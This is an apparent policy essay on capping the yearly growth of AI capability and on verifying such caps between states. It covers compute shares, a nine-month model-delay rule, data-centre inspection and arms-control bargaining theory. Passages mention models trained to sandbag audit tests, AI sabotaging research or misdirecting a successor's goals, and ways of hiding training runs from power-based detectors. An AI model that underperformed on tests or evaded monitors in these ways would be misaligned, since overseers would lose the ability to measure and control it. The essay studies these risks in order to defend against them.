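| Measure | Factor by which growth sped up | When |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.4 | October 2024 |
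| Anthropic's index of its own models | 1.9 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 | February 2026 |

An AI's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. The first two estimates come from Epoch AI, which links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. When it sorts models by type instead of date, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. One of its four measures, based on a set of tests called WeirdML, shows no acceleration.

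By far the largest change is in pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports this loss for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. A score of 0.69 would correspond to a choice between two.

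Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between fourfold and tenfold.

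People disagree about the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. In about March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply the ideas from that research together and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw thinks any more dramatic explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

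The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published scores may not correct for that.

The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR's reading of the curve, but the change is less clear. Anthropic's models had kept improving on this measure while OpenAI's barely moved, which fits gw's account. The capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR show no break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress on this can raise a model's test results while its loss hardly changes.

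Anthropic's acceleration has rival explanations too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR said AI had probably driven much of it but cited no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

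In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's finding by pointing out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled, but about a year earlier. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have been later to use large-scale reinforcement learning. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores and found that they fit quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived and growth 1.63 times as fast afterward.

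For a rate cap, the cause of the change matters more than its exact size. If companies were catching up or adopting a technique late, methods should go back to improving about three- or fourfold a year. If AI is doing more and more of the research, methods may improve faster every year, and a cap on compute will then slow capability growth less and less.

Even under the undramatic explanation, yearly steps can be large. A developer can be stuck for two years and then gain two years' progress in a few months, even though its compute has grown smoothly. In Powell's model, a rival has to worry about the size of that gain, whatever caused it.

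### Limits on research instead of training runs

The AI Futures Project tried to deal with research directly in its August 2026 proposals for the United States. It proposed several measures, to be introduced mostly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. Nobody could train a new frontier model during the pause, though companies could prepare for it by generating training data in advance, and researchers could still find ways to make existing models cheaper to run.

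Training could then resume on a small budget. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, for an effective budget of 10 percent.

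Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of both. Publication solves this problem because a company that did capability research on the published budget would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. But too much openness could make the safety research less relevant to a company's real models, because the company might keep its best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start at about 5 percent, allow some exceptions for secrets such as a model's design, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

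The larger loophole is in the 70 percent. A company could have a customer generate training data with its model and send the data back, or it could train on its records of what customers do. The group would ban both and put auditors inside the companies to check.

The group modelled these shares from when AI fully automates software engineering. It expects most of the extra time to come while capability is still relatively low, which is earlier than the group would like.

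A fixed share also doesn't limit how fast research compute grows. If a company's compute quadruples every year, so does the part it may use for research. Even a company that used all its compute for research before the rule cut that share to 10 percent would be back to its old amount of research compute in 20 months. To hold the growth of research compute to 58 percent a year, the government would have to lower the share from 10 percent to 4 percent after one year and to less than 2 percent after two.

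It therefore matters that the group would adjust the shares over time. Auditors would test companies' unreleased models, ideally with some secret tests, and the government would tighten the shares if capability rose too fast. The tests might focus on the ability to do AI research. Regulators could also use Epoch AI's method for estimating how much of a rise in its index came from extra compute and how much from better software, to see whether companies were getting around a compute limit by improving their methods.

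A company that wants to avoid tighter limits might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this. They could train a copy of the model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it had taught the model to hide its ability. But this instrument reacts to growth that has already happened, so regulators would learn of a large leap only afterward.

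Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In the group's model, progress under this rule is faster than under the compute shares at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones, because a fixed delay leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If the frontier rises 14 points a year on a capability index, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind. If the frontier rises twice as fast, the gap is 21 points. The rule slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and more as progress speeds up, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate research have less reason to oppose the rule.

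The rule would also let the public use a new model before the company's own researchers do, and it would delay the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or give its successor the wrong goals. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could use them to hide other work. Companies could also make an old model more useful without any new training by building better software around it.

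The nine-month rule does more than the other instruments to limit an intelligence explosion. But it does not cap yearly growth, and a breakthrough by human researchers could still produce a large jump in capability.

In the long run, the group prefers a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an irreversible disaster, and each company would have to keep that likelihood below a set level, such as 1 percent a month. If three companies stayed at that level for 18 months, the total chance of disaster would be about 42 percent. The group acknowledges that this is high. American aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. The group chose 1 percent a month as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of a China that did nothing.

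A risk ceiling would slow a company most when its systems were most dangerous, and it would reward precautions as well as delay. A company could, for instance, use a method that is ten times less efficient if people can monitor it more easily. But the results would depend on the assessors. Companies would press them to find little risk, and an assessor who looks only at the coming months might give companies no reason to invest in research that takes years. The group judges, without a projection, that a good version would give more time late in the process and that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game.

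A risk ceiling, like the safety tests of September 2026, does not limit how much AI capability can grow in a year, and a rival state may fear an AI that is both very capable and very obedient.

### Which number to limit

Governments could also limit capability itself instead of inputs. They would then need a measure that covers the abilities they care about and that companies can't easily manipulate.

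Pachocki proposes limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until people could monitor AI in a specified new way, and would then set the next limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that difference is more than a year and a half of progress, and a limit on loss would not have restricted any of it. Such a limit would also give companies good reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

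A limit based on how well a model predicts test text also has technical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit than they are. Regulators could correct for this fairly easily. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the harder problem that a company could deliberately make its model worse at predicting the test text while barely harming the abilities it wants. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

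Stein-Perlman also objects to any limit on the capability of finished models. Researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited, and if China stole those methods the United States would probably abandon the limit at once. He prefers caps on compute, followed by rules that delay the use of new models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects gains from reinforcement learning because it scores finished models. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.55. A cap of 6 points a year, starting from GPT-5, would have delayed GPT-5.4 Pro by ten months, to about January 2027.

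However, the index is not precise enough to enforce such a cap strictly. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than a whole year's allowance of 6 points. A company whose model scored slightly too high, or a government accused of cheating, could argue that the true value was within the limit.

METR's time horizon has a different weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that compliance with a limit on yearly growth would be easier to measure than compliance with a fixed ceiling of, say, 100 hours.

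But equal growth in the time horizon need not mean equal growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A yearly limit of a tenfold increase would allow a small step in one year and a large one in the next.

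The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR calculated in *METR Time Horizons* that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In OOMs, that is about twice the old pace, a much larger speed-up than Epoch AI's 40 percent. METR also finds the relevant abilities harder to measure as models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

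Any single capability score also needs a set limit on computing power during the test, because if models can do better by writing more before they answer, their score depends on how much computing power the tester lets them use. Two states could have models with the same permitted score, but the one with seven times as many chips could run more copies or let each copy work for longer. A cap on the score would not reduce this difference in power.

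### What a smooth index can hide

An index averages many abilities, so one of them can rise sharply while the total rises slowly. Suppose the index is the plain average of ten tests, each scored from 0 to 100, and the cap is 6 points a year. A developer that improved on nothing else could raise its score on one test from 30 to 90 in a year and stay within the cap. If that test measured how well AI can find enemy submarines, the balance of power might change far more than the index did.

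Steady improvement in every ability can also produce sudden results, because some tasks are worth nothing until someone completes them. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased one with the same pretraining. An incomplete proof doesn't solve the problem, so years of gradual improvement in mathematical reasoning can suddenly produce a solution. Similarly, a rival may still be able to retaliate after 90 percent of its missile submarines have been found, and may lose that ability only when the rest are found.

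A limit on average capability could hardly have spread Mythos's sudden gain in finding security flaws over several years. Separate limits on the most dangerous abilities would catch more of these jumps. The AI Futures Project has suggested one that tracks AI research ability, and governments could add others for cyberattack, weapons design or the tracking of submarines. They would have to choose the abilities in advance and accept that one bad result could halt a model that was harmless in every other way.

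The hardest part may be predicting which capabilities a given amount of growth will bring. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. If he is right, two governments could agree on exactly how far the curve may move next year without knowing what their rival will then be able to do.

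## How a yearly limit could be verified

Two governments that agree on a quantity to limit still have to check each other's figures, and no AI law yet provides a way to do that. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report their largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators have relied on figures that companies report about themselves and have had no independent technical means of confirming them.

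### Growth and the margin of error

Under a level cap, inspectors look each year for training runs above the same ceiling. A sudden expansion at a site is a warning, and a late finding is still useful because the ceiling hasn't moved. Under a rate cap, expansion is normal, so inspectors have to measure how much there was, starting from a figure that both sides accept. Their error has to be smaller than a year's permitted growth, and they have to finish before the next increase takes effect.

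If each side's limit is a percentage of its own base, a state that overstates its base by 20 percent would be allowed 20 percent too much in every later year. The parties also have to decide which compute belongs to each side. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because some developers mainly rent chips from cloud companies. A single schedule for all parties avoids both problems because it fixes each year's permitted amount in advance.

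Suppose the cap allows growth of 58 percent a year, and inspectors can estimate compute only to within a factor of two. Two states start with 100 units of compute each. One complies, while the other grows as much each year as the cap allows in two years.

| Years | Complying state | Possible estimates | Cheating state | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 79–317 | 251 | 126–502 |
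| 2 | 251 | 126–502 | 631 | 315–1,262 |
| 3 | 398 | 199–796 | 1,585 | 792–3,170 |
| 4 | 631 | 315–1,262 | 3,981 | 1,991–7,962 |

After one year, an estimate of 200 fits both states, so inspectors cannot tell a full year's violation from compliance. The error stays at a factor of two, but the ratio between the two states' compute grows by 58 percent a year, and in the fourth year the ranges of possible estimates no longer overlap. By then the cheating state has 6.3 times as much compute as the other. Measured by shares of compute, as before, its chance of winning a war has risen from 0.50 to 0.86. Inspectors can therefore catch a persistent cheat by counting several years together, but only after much of the power shift that the cap was supposed to spread out has already happened.

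To catch this cheat in the first year, inspectors would need estimates accurate to within a factor of about 1.26. Errors that change from year to year matter most. A method that always reads 30 percent low still gives the right growth rate, because the old and new figures are both 30 percent low.

Inspectors also need time to settle doubtful cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. The parties could postpone the next increase until the inspectors finish, but then either side could freeze the other's growth by repeatedly raising new questions.

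### Counting chips

The simplest check is an inventory, in which owners declare their chips and inspectors compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how much outsiders have learned about chip ownership from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and to owners nobody has identified.

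Epoch AI could match only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Governments with access to sales records should be able to locate more of them.

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could track every chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this would already work and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

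This method suits a rate cap well if the cap applies to each country's total stock of chips. The parties could then limit growth by agreeing how many chips factories deliver each year. Inspectors would count the chips, with an error far below a factor of two.

A cap on training runs is harder to check, because an inventory doesn't show how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that does useful work, ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they ran, but only that utilisation was between 22 and 90 percent, their best guess of 45 percent could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

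### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can narrow that range by comparing the work a site did with the work its owner declared, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The owner declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 50 percent utilisation, that run takes 5.6 million chip-hours, which leaves 23 percent of the site's chip-hours unexplained, enough for an undeclared run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared run takes 6.9 million chip-hours and only 4 percent is unexplained. If inspectors assume 50 percent utilisation, they could therefore wrongly suspect an honest developer that achieved only 40 percent.

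Power meters and devices that record traffic between chips would help inspectors judge which figure is right, and inspectors could fit them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concentrates on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where there is much less equipment to watch. But Baker and colleagues think the most accurate monitoring might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors, and the most thorough traffic recorders would require companies to redesign hardware that sits next to the chips. Using fewer sensors increases the error. Baker and colleagues consider external devices most suitable where a fairly large error is acceptable, so the devices are poorly suited to verifying a cap of 58 percent a year.

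A meter built into each chip could count operations directly. Ansari rates such a meter as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it. It would take another four years to put enough of the new chips into use. Over those five and a half to eight years, compute could grow 13- to 40-fold under a cap of 58 percent a year.

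Ansari finds that among 20 hardware methods, those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are ready now, but they work best when the owner cooperates. Baker and colleagues say the security features in today's AI chips can probably be hacked. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Ansari thinks chips that reveal tampering could be enough for a treaty, even if they can't prevent it. Nuclear inspectors rely on equipment of this kind.

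### Restricting sites to existing models

A ban on training, such as Plan A's opening halt, is easier to check than a limit on how much training is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding computers too small for a large training run, then checking that the rest aren't being used for one.

When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions show no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The detector needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, which inspectors could attach to a site's power supply without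 trusting the owner's equipment.

In simulations where the owner did not try to hide training runs, the detector found at least 96 percent of them within five minutes. It raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a large run. That would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding training runs. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, hiding also required roughly two to three and a half times as much compute to reach the same result.

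All the power data came from a model of a data centre, so the method still needs to be tested at a real one. The detector also responds to work other than AI training that has a similar rhythm. It can detect that training is happening, but not the size of the run. Under a rate cap, its main use would be to help confine training to a few sites, where inspectors could measure it more closely.

A site that only runs models can still contribute to research, so the parties might also want to know which model it is running. Certain chips can produce a signed certificate identifying the model, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that only one vendor supports this commercially, and only partially. The paper forecasts that companies could comply with such a requirement within two to three years.

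### Checking training records

A developer could hand over a complete record of a training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would pick segments at random, repeat them on their own chips and compare the results. They would then know how many operations the declared run took, which is the number that most rate caps limit.

Suppose verifiers divide a training run into 10,000 segments and repeat 100 of them, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 5 percent of the segments and repeating a false segment always exposes it, the chance of missing them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. For a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, repeating 1 percent takes 10²⁵ operations. At 50 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips could do this in 23 days, well within a year.

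Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to produce convincing records of work it never did, and researchers have not yet found reliable tests for every such case. Someone would also have to build a computing centre that both sides trust. Even perfect records of the reported runs would not show whether the developer had left others out.

Work on verification has begun on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the open letter of July 2026, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats AI computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that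 states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Auditors and staff

People inside a company can learn things that instruments can't detect, such as the purpose of an experiment. The AI Futures Project proposes putting auditors inside American companies, and thinks the United States could start pacing those companies with almost no preparation. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews and protection for whistleblowers might even be enough to check how companies use their compute.

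Auditors with an employee's access to an AI company would reassure Washington more than Beijing. China would have to either trust auditors who answer to the American government or send its own, and a foreign auditor with that access could learn the company's most valuable secrets.

Relying on staff to report violations needs little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 percent.

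Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that nobody can tell who has reported something. There they could say whether their employer's declarations about their own work are true. Rewards and asylum might encourage more people to come forward. But a determined government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about it.

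Baker and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods at once, and they list six that are largely independent: security features in chips, traffic recorders, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. But traffic recorders and power meters work only at sites that inspectors know about.

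### Undeclared compute

80,000 Hours' summary of Plan A says about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large sites that owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten expects inspectors to miss 1.5 percent of chips, which would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million frontier chips. If one owner had all the missed chips, each as fast as those in the earlier example, and could use them together at 50 percent utilisation, that owner could train a model the size of GPT-6 Astra in about eleven weeks.

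How far behind an undeclared project would stay depends on the limit placed on declared projects. Under a level cap, it could overtake them as soon as it exceeded the ceiling. Under a rate cap starting at today's frontier, the largest permitted run would grow tenfold in five years, and the undeclared project's 300,000 chips would then need about two years to match it. Matching the largest run permitted after ten years would take them 21 years. These figures assume that inspectors prevent the project from getting new chips.

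Another way to estimate the lag is to compare the hidden 1.5 percent of chips with the declared 98.5 percent, which is about 66 times larger. Growing 66-fold takes nine years at the capped pace of 0.2 OOMs a year and less than three at the uncapped pace of 0.7. But no single developer owns all the declared chips, and at the capped pace a hidden project would be only about four years behind a developer that owned a tenth of them.

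A cap near today's frontier is much easier to protect against hidden sites than a very low ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a site of that size would need more than six years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but would exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ in less than three days.

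The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one complementary source of evidence. To find smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become impossible before the other two tasks they examine, tracking new chips and supervising declared chips.

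### Research that leaves little trace

The other gap is research into better methods, much of which is done in small experiments. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and deliberately excluded smaller activities.

Suppose inspectors confirm that a rival's compute grew by exactly 58 percent in a year, but know only that its methods became between two and four times as efficient. Their highest estimate of its effective compute would still be twice their lowest.

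Inspectors could test finished models, interview researchers or track expensive experiments. Each would take inspectors closer to what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever as chips and methods improve. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the newest systems closely, so that people can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

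### Inspection strong enough to reveal secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because verification can conflict with security. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may help its rival attack or overtake it. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both would like one.

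AI has two advantages for verification. First, inspectors checking a rate cap on compute need to establish only whether the total grew by more than the permitted percentage. Second, computers can examine secret data without showing it to anyone. Baker and colleagues describe a jointly guarded computing centre in which the inspecting side controls the machines and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. The machines could examine a model and its training records, but only a short result, such as pass or fail, would come out. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, likewise calls for states to be able to verify claims about AI without exposing proprietary information or making the systems less secure.

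The monitoring equipment could be a threat, since a power meter might contain a hidden microphone or a way to sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, public designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. The list of data centres could also be used to choose targets for an attack, though the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

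Some information is sensitive however carefully inspectors handle it. An inspection might show that a state has far fewer chips than its rival believed. The rival would then think itself more likely to win a war, and the state would have weakened its bargaining position by proving its honesty. A government may therefore refuse to admit inspectors even if their instruments are good. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy depends on.

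Governments could at least learn the limits of verification before they need a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures.

### The dispute over publishing all research

Plan A avoids much of the problem by making most of the secrets public, including research centres' code and training methods, so a foreign inspector would have little left to steal there. According to 80,000 Hours, the inspectors' equipment would still cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

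A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that sharing all research could be disastrous. Researchers might discover a training method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and if they published it, controls on giant data centres would no longer help. The commenter would instead restrict knowledge of advanced methods to people with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime, as the United States has done with some military research since the Second World War. American and Chinese officials would be permanently present in each other's laboratories.

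Another participant asked how that arrangement could last. Both governments would learn of any dangerous method as soon as someone found it, and each could secretly use it. The deal would hold only if each government feared the technology enough to refuse to run it even if the other might. The critic conceded that such a discovery would still be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years of it at 95 percent. In this view, the main purpose of secrecy is to delay the discovery.

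A defender of the plan replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but did not rule out a stricter version if governments wanted one and could limit the harm. Another participant thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make the feared discovery, because about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, inspectors could control most of this research by controlling the chips.

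But the number of chips grows enormously under Plan A, so a published breakthrough would have far more hardware to run on. A contributor who had worked on the scenario for months suggested a variant that tightly restricts the supply of chips and lets methods improve. The contributor thought that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The limit would also apply to chips, which inspectors can count, and inspectors would have less research to police.

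## Does a slower pace preserve bargaining room or only postpone the decisive shift?

If a yearly limit held AI growth down and inspectors could confirm it, a state that was losing ground would face a series of small losses instead of one large one. In the worked example at the start, a rising state's chance of winning a war went from 0.30 to 0.75 in three equal steps, each small enough to pass Powell's one-period test. But if the declining state expects those steps to leave it at its rival's mercy, it may prefer to fight at the beginning, while its chances are best.

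### Looking further ahead than next year

Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war even when two states know everything about each other and can bargain in every period. In his condition for war, the declining state compares what it would get by fighting now with what would be left for it once its rival could use its later strength. For this comparison, it uses the later date at which the rival's expected payoff from war, discounted for the wait, is highest.

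A discount factor measures how much a state cares about the future. At a yearly factor of 0.95, a benefit next year is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today, and a benefit in ten years is worth about 60 percent.

As before, the prize yields 1 a year, war destroys a share *d* of it, and the rising state would win a war today with probability *p*. In *T* years its chance will be *q*, and from then on it can insist on at least *q*(1 − *d*) a year. With a discount factor of *f*, that is worth *f*ᵀ*q*(1 − *d*) a year when averaged over the whole future. The declining state can get at most the rest, even if its rival hands over the entire prize until year *T*. If it fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). War must therefore come at some point if

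*f*ᵀ*q* − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the right side is 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.95 and three steps, the left side is 0.95³ × 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.34. The declining state can expect 0.56 a year from fighting and at most 0.49 from waiting, so it fights, even though every step passes Powell's test. If it looked only one or two years ahead, the left side would be 0.13 or 0.24, both below 0.25, and it would have no reason to fight.

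If the same rise takes ten equal steps, the left side falls to 0.15 and the condition for war is not met. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, ten steps give 0.38, and war follows. The table shows how many years the rise would have to take for the condition to fail.

| Yearly discount factor | Value today of 1 in ten years | Years the rise would have to take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 7 |
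| 0.97 | 0.74 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 31 |

In this model, slowing the shift helps only to the extent that states discount the future. A very patient state responds to the total shift, which is 0.45 at any speed. If the rising state stopped at 0.54, the total would be 0.24, and the shift would give even the most patient rival no reason to fight. A limit on the final gap between the two sides can therefore reassure patient states in a way that a speed limit can't.

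A cap of 58 percent a year may not slow the shift much either. If power depended only on training compute, three years of fivefold annual growth would take about ten and a half years under the cap. That is long enough to preserve bargaining room at a discount factor of 0.95, but not at 0.99. If methods also kept improving threefold a year despite the cap, three years of uncapped growth in effective compute would take only about five years under the cap, which is too short even at 0.95.

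Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after some delay. If a halt holds the rising state's chance at 0.30 for ten years before the three-year rise begins, the peak is 13 years away at the start, and with a factor of 0.95 the left side is only 0.09. The declining state loses nothing by waiting while the halt lasts. When the halt ends, the left side is 0.34, and the declining state has the same reason to attack as it would have had without the halt.

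These calculations assume that everybody knows how far the rise will go. Nobody knows that about AI, and the uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the patient state, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps ahead of it, sees only an even chance that the rise will happen, the expected final probability falls from 0.75 to 0.525 and the left side from 0.38 to 0.17. If it learned within the first three years that the rise was real, it would fight then, but after that the remaining rise would be too small to justify a war. A slower pace therefore helps even when states are patient, because it leaves more time for alarming forecasts to turn out wrong.

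### Economic growth and deliberate build-ups

Ordinary economic growth rarely shifts power fast enough to fail either test. Suppose two economies start equal, one grows by 7 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. The faster grower's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first year and to 0.81 after 30 years, but the left side of Krainin's condition never exceeds 0.10, even at a discount factor of 0.99. By the same rule, if one of two equal AI powers increased its compute fivefold in a year while the other's grew by 58 percent, the first power's chance of winning would reach 0.76 within that year.

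In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher describes Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace almost always come from a decision to build new military power, such as nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but they chose not to build powerful armed forces, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat.

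Such a decision takes years to produce results. A stronger rival that can see the programme can threaten to strike before it is finished, and a government that expects this has no reason to start. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a build-up that everyone can observe therefore never leads to war, because war requires uncertainty about whether a state is building. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop a nuclear programme that did not exist.

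If the theory is right, a cap could help keep the peace by making growth easier to interpret. A huge new data centre might otherwise be a commercial investment or the start of a bid for dominance, but under a cap, rivals could treat any growth above the schedule as a warning, whatever its purpose. However, the theory works best for things a rival can see and could destroy without bringing unbearable harm on itself. That rules out better training methods, and probably also the data centres of a nuclear power.

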